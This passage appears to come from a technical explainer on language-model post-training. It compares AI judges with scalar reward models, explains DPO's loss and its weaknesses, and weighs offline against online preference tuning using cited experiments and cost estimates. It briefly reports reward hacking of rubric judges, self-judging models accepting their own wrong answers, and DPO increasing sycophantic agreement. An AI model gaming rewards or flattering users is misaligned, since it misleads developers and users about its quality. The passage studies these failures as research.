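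With V4, DeepSeek has probably come closer than any other major developer to removing the offline step, and has shown that the approach is practical at a very large scale. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so not having to hold a second model of similar size in memory is an obvious advantage. The evidence about quality is weak, though. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the scoring as "highly robust" and the performance as superior, but gives no figures for either and doesn't compare the model with a policy trained against a scalar reward model. NVIDIA, with comparable resources, chose to train separate judges for Nemotron 3.

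### Changing the criteria in writing

A developer with a general judge can start training as soon as the prompt is ready, and can edit the criteria later, as NVIDIA does with its judges' principles. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to search for sources and write long answers with citations, uses a weighted rubric much like that of Yu and colleagues. Weights can be negative, so the reward is:

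reward = sum of (weight × credit) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 2 to citing reliable sources and a weight of 1 to discussing the main objection. Two reports both cite reliable sources and earn half credit for discussing the objection, so each scores (2 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.83. One is full of irrelevant background, but the rubric has no criterion for padding, so the reward doesn't discourage it.

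The developer notices this and adds the criterion "contains irrelevant material" with a weight of −1, which requires no new preference pairs. The padded report now earns (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5, while the other still earns 0.83.

*DR Tulu* also argues that concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's biases and make its scores more consistent. That may be true, but concrete criteria don't protect against reward hacking, which also occurred with the rubric-based judge that Liu and colleagues tested at Meta and Yale.

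Written criteria are also limited to what people can put into words. Labelers can often tell that one story is funnier or one apology more sincere without being able to explain why. A reward model can learn from such choices to some extent, but nobody can turn them into a rubric. General judges have learned some of these preferences from their own training, but a developer whose users have unusual preferences may still need to collect comparisons.

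### A judge that keeps up with the policy

When the same model is both policy and judge, the policy can't become more capable than the judge, and any improvement in the model's reasoning can also make it better at judging. A separate judge can lose accuracy as the policy improves, and a stronger policy can exploit it.

A model that judges its own answers can still be rewarded for wrong ones, because it makes the same errors when judging as when answering. If it has learned a false statement, it will produce the statement and then accept it. A separate judge might make as many mistakes, but some would be different. In Zhou's experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model trained on its own verdicts came to accept nearly all its answers without getting any more of them right.

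Self-judging doesn't always fail this way. In Google's experiment on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, and people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. Whitehouse and colleagues' self-judging model also improved, perhaps because it could reason before scoring, unlike Zhou's. But Google's judge scored without reasoning first, so reasoning isn't always necessary.

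One possible explanation is that judging is often easier than writing. A model may be unable to write a good summary on the first attempt but still identify which of its summaries is better. Self-judging then helps the policy produce its best work more reliably, but it can't easily add knowledge that both the writer and the judge lack.

### When the standard moves

Google's judge stayed frozen while the policy changed. In K2 and DeepSeek-V4, the judge also changes, which makes progress harder to measure. If the average score rises from 6 to 8 over a month of training, the responses may have improved, or the judge may have become more lenient.

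Developers can check by having the new judge rescore the old responses. If these now average 7.5, leniency accounts for 1.5 points of the rise and better responses for only half a point. Even that half-point depends on the new judge's preferences, so having a frozen copy of the original judge score both the old and new responses is also worthwhile.

Leniency alone does little harm to training with GRPO, which compares scores only within a group. A shift in which kinds of answers the judge scores higher is more serious. If the judge gradually starts giving confident answers higher scores, it will reward the policy for confidence, and the updated model may then score confidence even higher. Under joint training, the same weights produce the responses and the verdicts, so an update meant to improve one can also change the other. A frozen scalar reward model doesn't drift because its weights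 are fixed, although it has many other faults.

### A less direct link to people

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model estimates the probability that a person would prefer one response to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing this with a different quantity, the probability that an AI model would prefer it:

P_human(A preferred to B) → P_AI(A preferred to B)

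How much this matters depends on how closely the judge agrees with people and on how their disagreements affect training. On Reddit summaries, Google's large judge agreed with people 78% of the time. Human labelers of the same dataset agreed with each other 73–77% of the time, so by this measure the judge was as good as another person.

But disagreements with a judge can affect training differently from disagreements among people. When many labelers disagree more or less at random, their errors partly cancel out in reward fitting, whereas a judge's errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose two summaries are equally good except that one is longer. If half the labelers choose the longer one, a reward model fitted to their choices learns that length doesn't matter. If the judge always chooses the longer one, the policy learns to write long summaries, even though the judge agreed with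 half the labelers.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* warns that reinforcement learning could amplify such biases, and recommends treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. The warning applies to any AI-generated labels, whether or not developers fit a reward model to them. But developers who fit a reward model can inspect a sample of the stored labels and correct mistakes before training starts. Without a reward model, direct scores go straight into the policy's updates, so someone has to check them during training.

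Human opinions influence DeepSeek-V4 even more indirectly. A few human annotations help train the judge, and the judge's scores train specialist models for different subjects. More than ten of these specialists then teach the final model, much as Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from its teachers. If the final model has an annoying habit, it may be hard to tell whether the annotations, the rubrics, the judge or one of the teachers caused it.

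### Keeping the judge anchored

To address these problems, Moonshot keeps updating the critic with results from K2's training on mathematics and coding problems, where a program determines which solutions are right. If the critic prefers a wrong solution to a correct one, these results reveal the mistake, and training can correct it. The solutions come from the current policy, so the critic also trains on the kinds of errors the policy is making now.

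Anchoring the critic to mathematics gives it a source of truth outside the model. This should help most with errors in logic and calculation, including those in essays and reports. It is much less certain to improve judgments of tone, humor or tact. Reasoning judges did worse than scalar models on NVIDIA's test of qualities such as clarity, possibly because they give too much weight to correctness, and training on mathematics could make this imbalance worse.

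Developers can also use human labels to correct the judge. They don't need labels for every type of response, since a judge that is already good may need only occasional correction. *A Statistical Perspective* describes recent work that combines many biased AI labels with a few reliable human ones, and proves that under certain conditions this can recover people's actual preferences. DeepSeek uses a small set of human annotations for a similar purpose, but doesn't say how many.

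A second judge from another developer is an easier check to set up, but it is less reliable than it seems. Even Zhou's panel of judges from three model families accepted more than half of the self-judging model's wrong answers. Different models are trained on much of the same text, and the same tricks often work on them. Human evaluation at regular intervals is slower and more expensive, but it needs far fewer comparisons than fitting a reward model. At Google's estimate of $0.67 per comparison, 500 comparisons at each of ten points during training would cost $3,350, about 5% of the cost of 100,000 labels for a new reward model.

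## Does the policy still need offline preference tuning before online training?

A policy can start online training without offline preference tuning, as InstructGPT did in 2022 and Nemotron 3 and DeepSeek-V4 did more recently. But a short round of DPO on existing preference pairs takes little compute compared with online training, and Olmo 3's final model was better with one. DPO is less convincing as a replacement for online training, because with the same preference data, a policy usually improves more when it learns from its own fresh responses.

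### How DPO works

Online reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best balance between high rewards and little drift from its starting point. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, DPO begins with the mathematical solution to this problem. For any reward r, the ideal policy is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

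Here π_ref is the frozen starting model, β is the strength of the drift penalty, and Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the equation gives the reward for which a policy would be ideal:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it in practice. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels out. DPO can therefore use β · log(π / π_ref) as an "implicit reward" and apply the same loss as reward fitting:

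loss = −log sigmoid( β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Suppose β is 1, and training has made the chosen response three times as probable as at the start and the rejected response half as probable. Their implicit rewards are about 1.10 and −0.69, a gap of 1.79. The model therefore predicts that people would prefer the chosen response 86% of the time, and the loss is 0.15.

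DPO needs no separate reward model because the policy acts as its own. The loss uses only the probabilities of two stored responses, so the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training.

Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall while the policy gets worse. If the chosen response became half as probable and the rejected one a twelfth as probable, the loss would again be 0.15, but the policy would write the chosen response less often than before. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a Thomson Reuters model whose DPO loss has an extra term to prevent this. The term rewards the policy for keeping the chosen response probable. They also average the implicit reward over the words in a response, because a sum depends on the response's length.

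### Why a policy makes a weak reward model

An implicit reward model and an ordinary scalar reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss. The scalar model calculates its score from an internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the individual words.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar and implicit reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The scalar models were generally more accurate on new responses similar to those in the training data, and on paraphrased or translated versions. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both.

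The team traced the difference to the implicit models' reliance on exact wording. When DPO raises the reward of "The meeting is on Tuesday", it makes those particular words more probable. The reward of "They're meeting on Tuesday" may not rise, and it can fall. A scalar model represents the two sentences similarly, so raising the score of one tends to raise the score of the other.

Razin and colleagues reached the same main conclusions for a simple judge whose reward is the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. This judge has the same advantage over DPO's implicit reward as the scalar model does.

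### The same preference data, used offline and online

A weaker reward model should lead to a weaker policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models on human preference pairs to summarize Reddit posts. It used DPO for both the offline and online versions, so the choice of algorithm couldn't explain the result.

The offline version trained the policy directly on the stored pairs. For the online version, the team first fitted a scalar reward model to those pairs. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst as a new pair. Both versions started from the same supervised model and used the same settings and number of training steps.

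With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline policy's. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the preference data. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. To check that the policies weren't just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, the team measured how well they met the mathematical objective that both methods share, and the online policy did better on that too.

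The result is surprising because the online version had no extra information about what people prefer. Its reward model learned from the same pairs, and the policy wrote the fresh summaries. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods should find equally good policies under ideal conditions, including perfect optimization. They then test several possible reasons for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
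|---|---|
| Online training took more steps | Both versions took the same number, and a second offline round helped less than an online one |
| Fresh responses add information about preferences | The reward model that ranked them had learned only from the stored pairs |
| Offline DPO controls drift less well | Both versions used the same penalty |
| Fresh responses make the policy easier to optimize | Nearly tripling the amount of fresh data barely raised the win rate |
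| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the stored responses came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, so this leaves the cause unexplained |

The team doesn't rule out that some of these factors contribute, but none seems to explain the whole gap.

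### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognize than to write. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for recognizing one, and online training then searches for a policy that does well by that rule. Offline DPO has to find a good policy directly, from a much larger set of possibilities. In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

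If the explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. The team tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, which take little skill to write, online training improved the DPO policy's win rate by only about one point. The other test used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. A model would have to know the human summary to judge by this measure, and could then copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

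Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. On new examples, the implicit reward model was right 99.3% of the time and the scalar model 98.0%, yet the implicit model couldn't write a single correct route. An implicit reward model can therefore learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing can't by itself explain its lower accuracy elsewhere.

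Reliance on exact wording might also explain Swamy's two special cases. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so this reliance would do less harm in both cases. The summary experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Online training doesn't always outperform offline preference tuning, either. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that when the Allen Institute for AI compared the two methods while developing an open model, PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. The developers hadn't tuned PPO thoroughly and thought that more work could improve it. But PPO took about 28 hours on two servers, about 14 times the server time of DPO, which took about four hours on one.

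Swamy's experiment supports online training, but it doesn't support skipping reward fitting, because its online rewards came from a fitted model. A developer could have a general judge supply the rankings instead, and the result would then depend on how good those rankings were.

### Between offline and online

Developers can also refresh the policy's responses only occasionally. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes "semi-online" DPO, in which a copy of the policy writes the responses and the developer updates the copy every s training steps. Training is fully online when s is 1 and offline when s is the length of the whole run. With s at 100, a run of 1,000 steps needs ten sets of responses, and a slow judge can score each set in bulk instead of delaying every step.

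Large training runs often work this way even when their developers call them online. Thomson's policy learns from rollouts that can be up to five versions old. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model from the company Paradigma that learned from even older rollouts. In its first round of reinforcement learning, each batch of 5,632 rollouts was used for an average of 19 updates. The model improved quickly for 213 updates, but then drifted too far from the version that had generated the rollouts, and its rewards eventually collapsed. A second round averaged nine updates per batch and became unstable after 179 updates. The team also used learning rates at least ten times higher than usual, so old rollouts may not have been the only cause.

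### DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning

Even if online training beats DPO, a policy might still benefit from having DPO first. The most direct evidence comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on a later family of open models. The developers got better results from reinforcement learning after DPO than from reinforcement learning straight after supervised fine-tuning.

The scores of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model show where each stage helped.

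| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

DPO accounted for nearly all of the improvement in code and most of the improvement in chat, while reinforcement learning accounted for all of the improvement in following instructions. Reinforcement learning might have produced some of DPO's gains if it had come first, so the table alone doesn't show how much worse the final model would be without DPO.

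Olmo 3's DPO stage didn't need human labels. For each of 200,000 prompts, the developers paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and assumed the larger model's was better. DPO on these pairs improved the policy, even though training it only to imitate the larger model's responses made it worse.

Even weak models can supply useful preference pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), tuning an 8-billion-parameter policy on pairs of responses from models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters raised its average score on 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4.

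DPO can also make models more likely to agree with users when they shouldn't, and reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily reverse this. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of such agreement in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. The rate was higher when the training pairs came only from pairing a large model with a small one, which costs little in labeling, than when they came only from a GPT judge.

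### Thomson and Limite

Thomson started from Qwen3.5, an open model that could already follow instructions. After teaching it new material, Chen and colleagues used DPO instead of a separate round of supervised fine-tuning, because supervised fine-tuning quickly damaged the model's general abilities. They ran 382 DPO steps on a broad mixture of tasks and 67 on research with search tools.

To test whether this had prepared the policy for reinforcement learning, they measured "reward@k", the best reward among k responses to a prompt, on average. Suppose four responses earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Reward@1 is their mean, 0.45. Reward@2 is the average of the higher reward in each possible pair, 0.6, and reward@4 is the highest of all four, 0.8. A policy with a high reward@1 gives good answers reliably. If its reward@k keeps rising with k, it produces some much better answers, which reinforcement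 learning can make more common.

DPO raised reward@k at every value of k in all four groups of held-out tasks, which suggests that the policy became more reliable without losing its best responses. But Chen and colleagues measured this before reinforcement learning, so the results show that DPO provides a promising starting point but don't show whether it improves the final model.

The offline stage also made stronger judges practical, since they only had to label a fixed set of pairs once. Some pairs didn't need a judge. For example, one common problem was that models answered research questions without searching and invented their sources, so a program paired such an answer with a response that began by running a search.

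Limite's results were more mixed. Its short DPO stage used 17,920 pairs from the mathematics part of Olmo 3's DPO data, in 140 updates of 128 pairs each.

| Test | Change after DPO | Change after first round of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +3.4 | +5.1 |
| AIME 2026 | +1.9 | +4.0 |
| HMMT February 2025 | +5.7 | +4.6 |
| HMMT February 2026 | −2.3 | +10.6 |
| APEX Shortlist | −1.5 | +11.6 |
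| BeyondAIME | −4.9 | +13.0 |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | −4.7 | +9.7 |

The average change was −0.3 points after DPO and +8.4 after reinforcement learning. Some of DPO's losses may come from the token limit in Prignano and colleagues' tests. DPO made responses much longer, and the tests behind the table's scores cut them off at 61,440 tokens. On ArXivMath, the average response grew from about 41,000 tokens to 65,000 under a higher limit, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer. Reinforcement learning then made responses shorter than they had been before DPO, so some of its gains may simply have reversed DPO's losses.

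### When online training is expensive

DPO makes more sense as the final stage when each rollout is expensive. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer difficult questions by searching the web. They first tried GRPO, where 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. For the final model, they used supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on about 21,000 pairs, with no online reinforcement learning.

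The table compares the result with WebExplorer, another 8-billion-parameter model, which did use online reinforcement learning.

| Test | OffSeeker before DPO | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
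| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score by one to four points, but WebExplorer still scored higher on three of the six tests. The models had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of online training. The effect of online reinforcement learning on other research agents varies widely. It raised WebSailor-v2 (30 billion parameters) from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH, while DeepDive (9 billion) fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

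Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search cost during training as zero, but this leaves out the cost of producing the responses for the pairs, which required the model to research each task several times. Those searches only have to happen once, though, and other developers can reuse the published pairs.

### A better start isn't always a better finish

Testing a policy just before reinforcement learning can be a misleading way to choose an offline method. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained small Qwen models on logic puzzles with several versions of supervised fine-tuning, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning setup. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method that scored best before reinforcement learning scored worst afterward.

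That method trained the policy only on words to which it already assigned a fairly high probability. This can make its answers more reliable but leave fewer alternatives to explore during reinforcement learning. *PriFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which one method produced a stronger supervised model than standard fine-tuning, but that model improved less with reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize a different problem. The training examples usually come from another model and contain reasoning that the policy would rarely follow on its own. Their method gives less weight to words that lead into such reasoning. With it, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 38.3% of the puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.1% after standard fine-tuning.

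These experiments compare supervised methods, so they don't show that DPO harms later training. DPO also learns from rejected responses and limits drift from the starting model. But the same problem can still arise with DPO, since Olmo 3 and Limite both used pairs written entirely by other models. The experiments' rankings apply less well to DPO than their practical lesson, which is that developers should compare policies after reinforcement learning rather than before it.

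Scores before reinforcement learning can sometimes indicate which policy will do best afterward. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that on-policy distillation, the method by which Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from its teachers, prepared the policy for reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning on the same material. Among the distilled policies, the one with the highest accuracy before reinforcement learning also had the highest afterward, at 43.1%.

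A capable policy may not need any preparation before online training. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trained customer-support agents with GRPO, starting from either an ordinary chat model or one that had first imitated a teacher. The ordinary model ended up answering more questions itself but matched customers' intentions less well. The researchers suspect that the other model kept some of the teacher's habits through GRPO.

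### What developers do

Recent pipelines differ on whether to use DPO and where to put it.

| Model | Place of DPO | Size of the DPO stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Before reinforcement learning | About four hours on one server in the comparison with PPO |
| Llama 4 (2025) | After reinforcement learning | "Lightweight", according to Meta |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | Before reinforcement learning | 200,000 pairs |
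| Nemotron 3 (2025–2026) | Not one of the main stages | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Not one of the main stages | – |
| Thomson (2026) | Before reinforcement learning, in two rounds | 449 steps |
| Limite 1B (2026) | Before reinforcement learning | 140 steps, 17,920 pairs |

Meta said in its Llama 4 announcement that too much supervised fine-tuning and DPO can restrict a model's exploration during online training. Zhang's results raise the same concern. Nemotron 3 and DeepSeek-V4 show that large developers can skip offline preference tuning, but these two have the resources for a great deal of online training, so their choice may not suit a smaller project.

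### What skipping DPO saves

DPO requires compute to create the preference pairs as well as to train on them. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter policy generates four responses to each prompt, and each prompt and response together total 1,000 tokens. A general judge of the same size generates 1,000 tokens about each response, and the best and worst responses become a pair. DPO training then takes about eight operations per parameter for each token, six to train the policy and two to run the frozen copy on the same text.

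An online step with 1,024 rollouts takes about 9.8 × 10^16 operations, including generation, judging and training. The table gives the compute for DPO as an equivalent number of online steps, and the other figures in units of 10^19 operations.

| DPO data | Writing responses | Judging | Training | Total | Equivalent online steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 new pairs | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 3.20 | 325 |
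| 18,000 new pairs | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 59 |
| 18,000 existing pairs | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 23 |

Skipping DPO saves computing only if the policy can catch up in fewer extra online steps than the table shows. For a 1,200-step run, making and using 100,000 new pairs adds 27% to the computing, so skipping them could be worthwhile. Using 18,000 existing pairs adds only 2%, or the equivalent of 23 steps. The developers of Olmo 3 trained their 32-billion-parameter model online for 750 steps and later extended the run to 2,300, at which point the model was still improving. In runs of that length, 23 steps is little extra computing for a better start, though Limite's results show that DPO doesn't guarantee one.

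The case for DPO is even stronger when rollouts use paid services, because each extra online step adds fees. These were about $7 per step in OffSeeker's GRPO trial.

Human labels for 18,000 pairs, however, would cost about $12,000 at $0.67 each, more than the $10,300 estimated earlier for training a policy. In ordinary RLHF, developers have already bought labeled pairs to fit the reward model and can reuse them for DPO at no extra labeling cost. A developer who replaces the reward model with a general judge doesn't have those pairs and would need to use public ones or have the judge label new ones.
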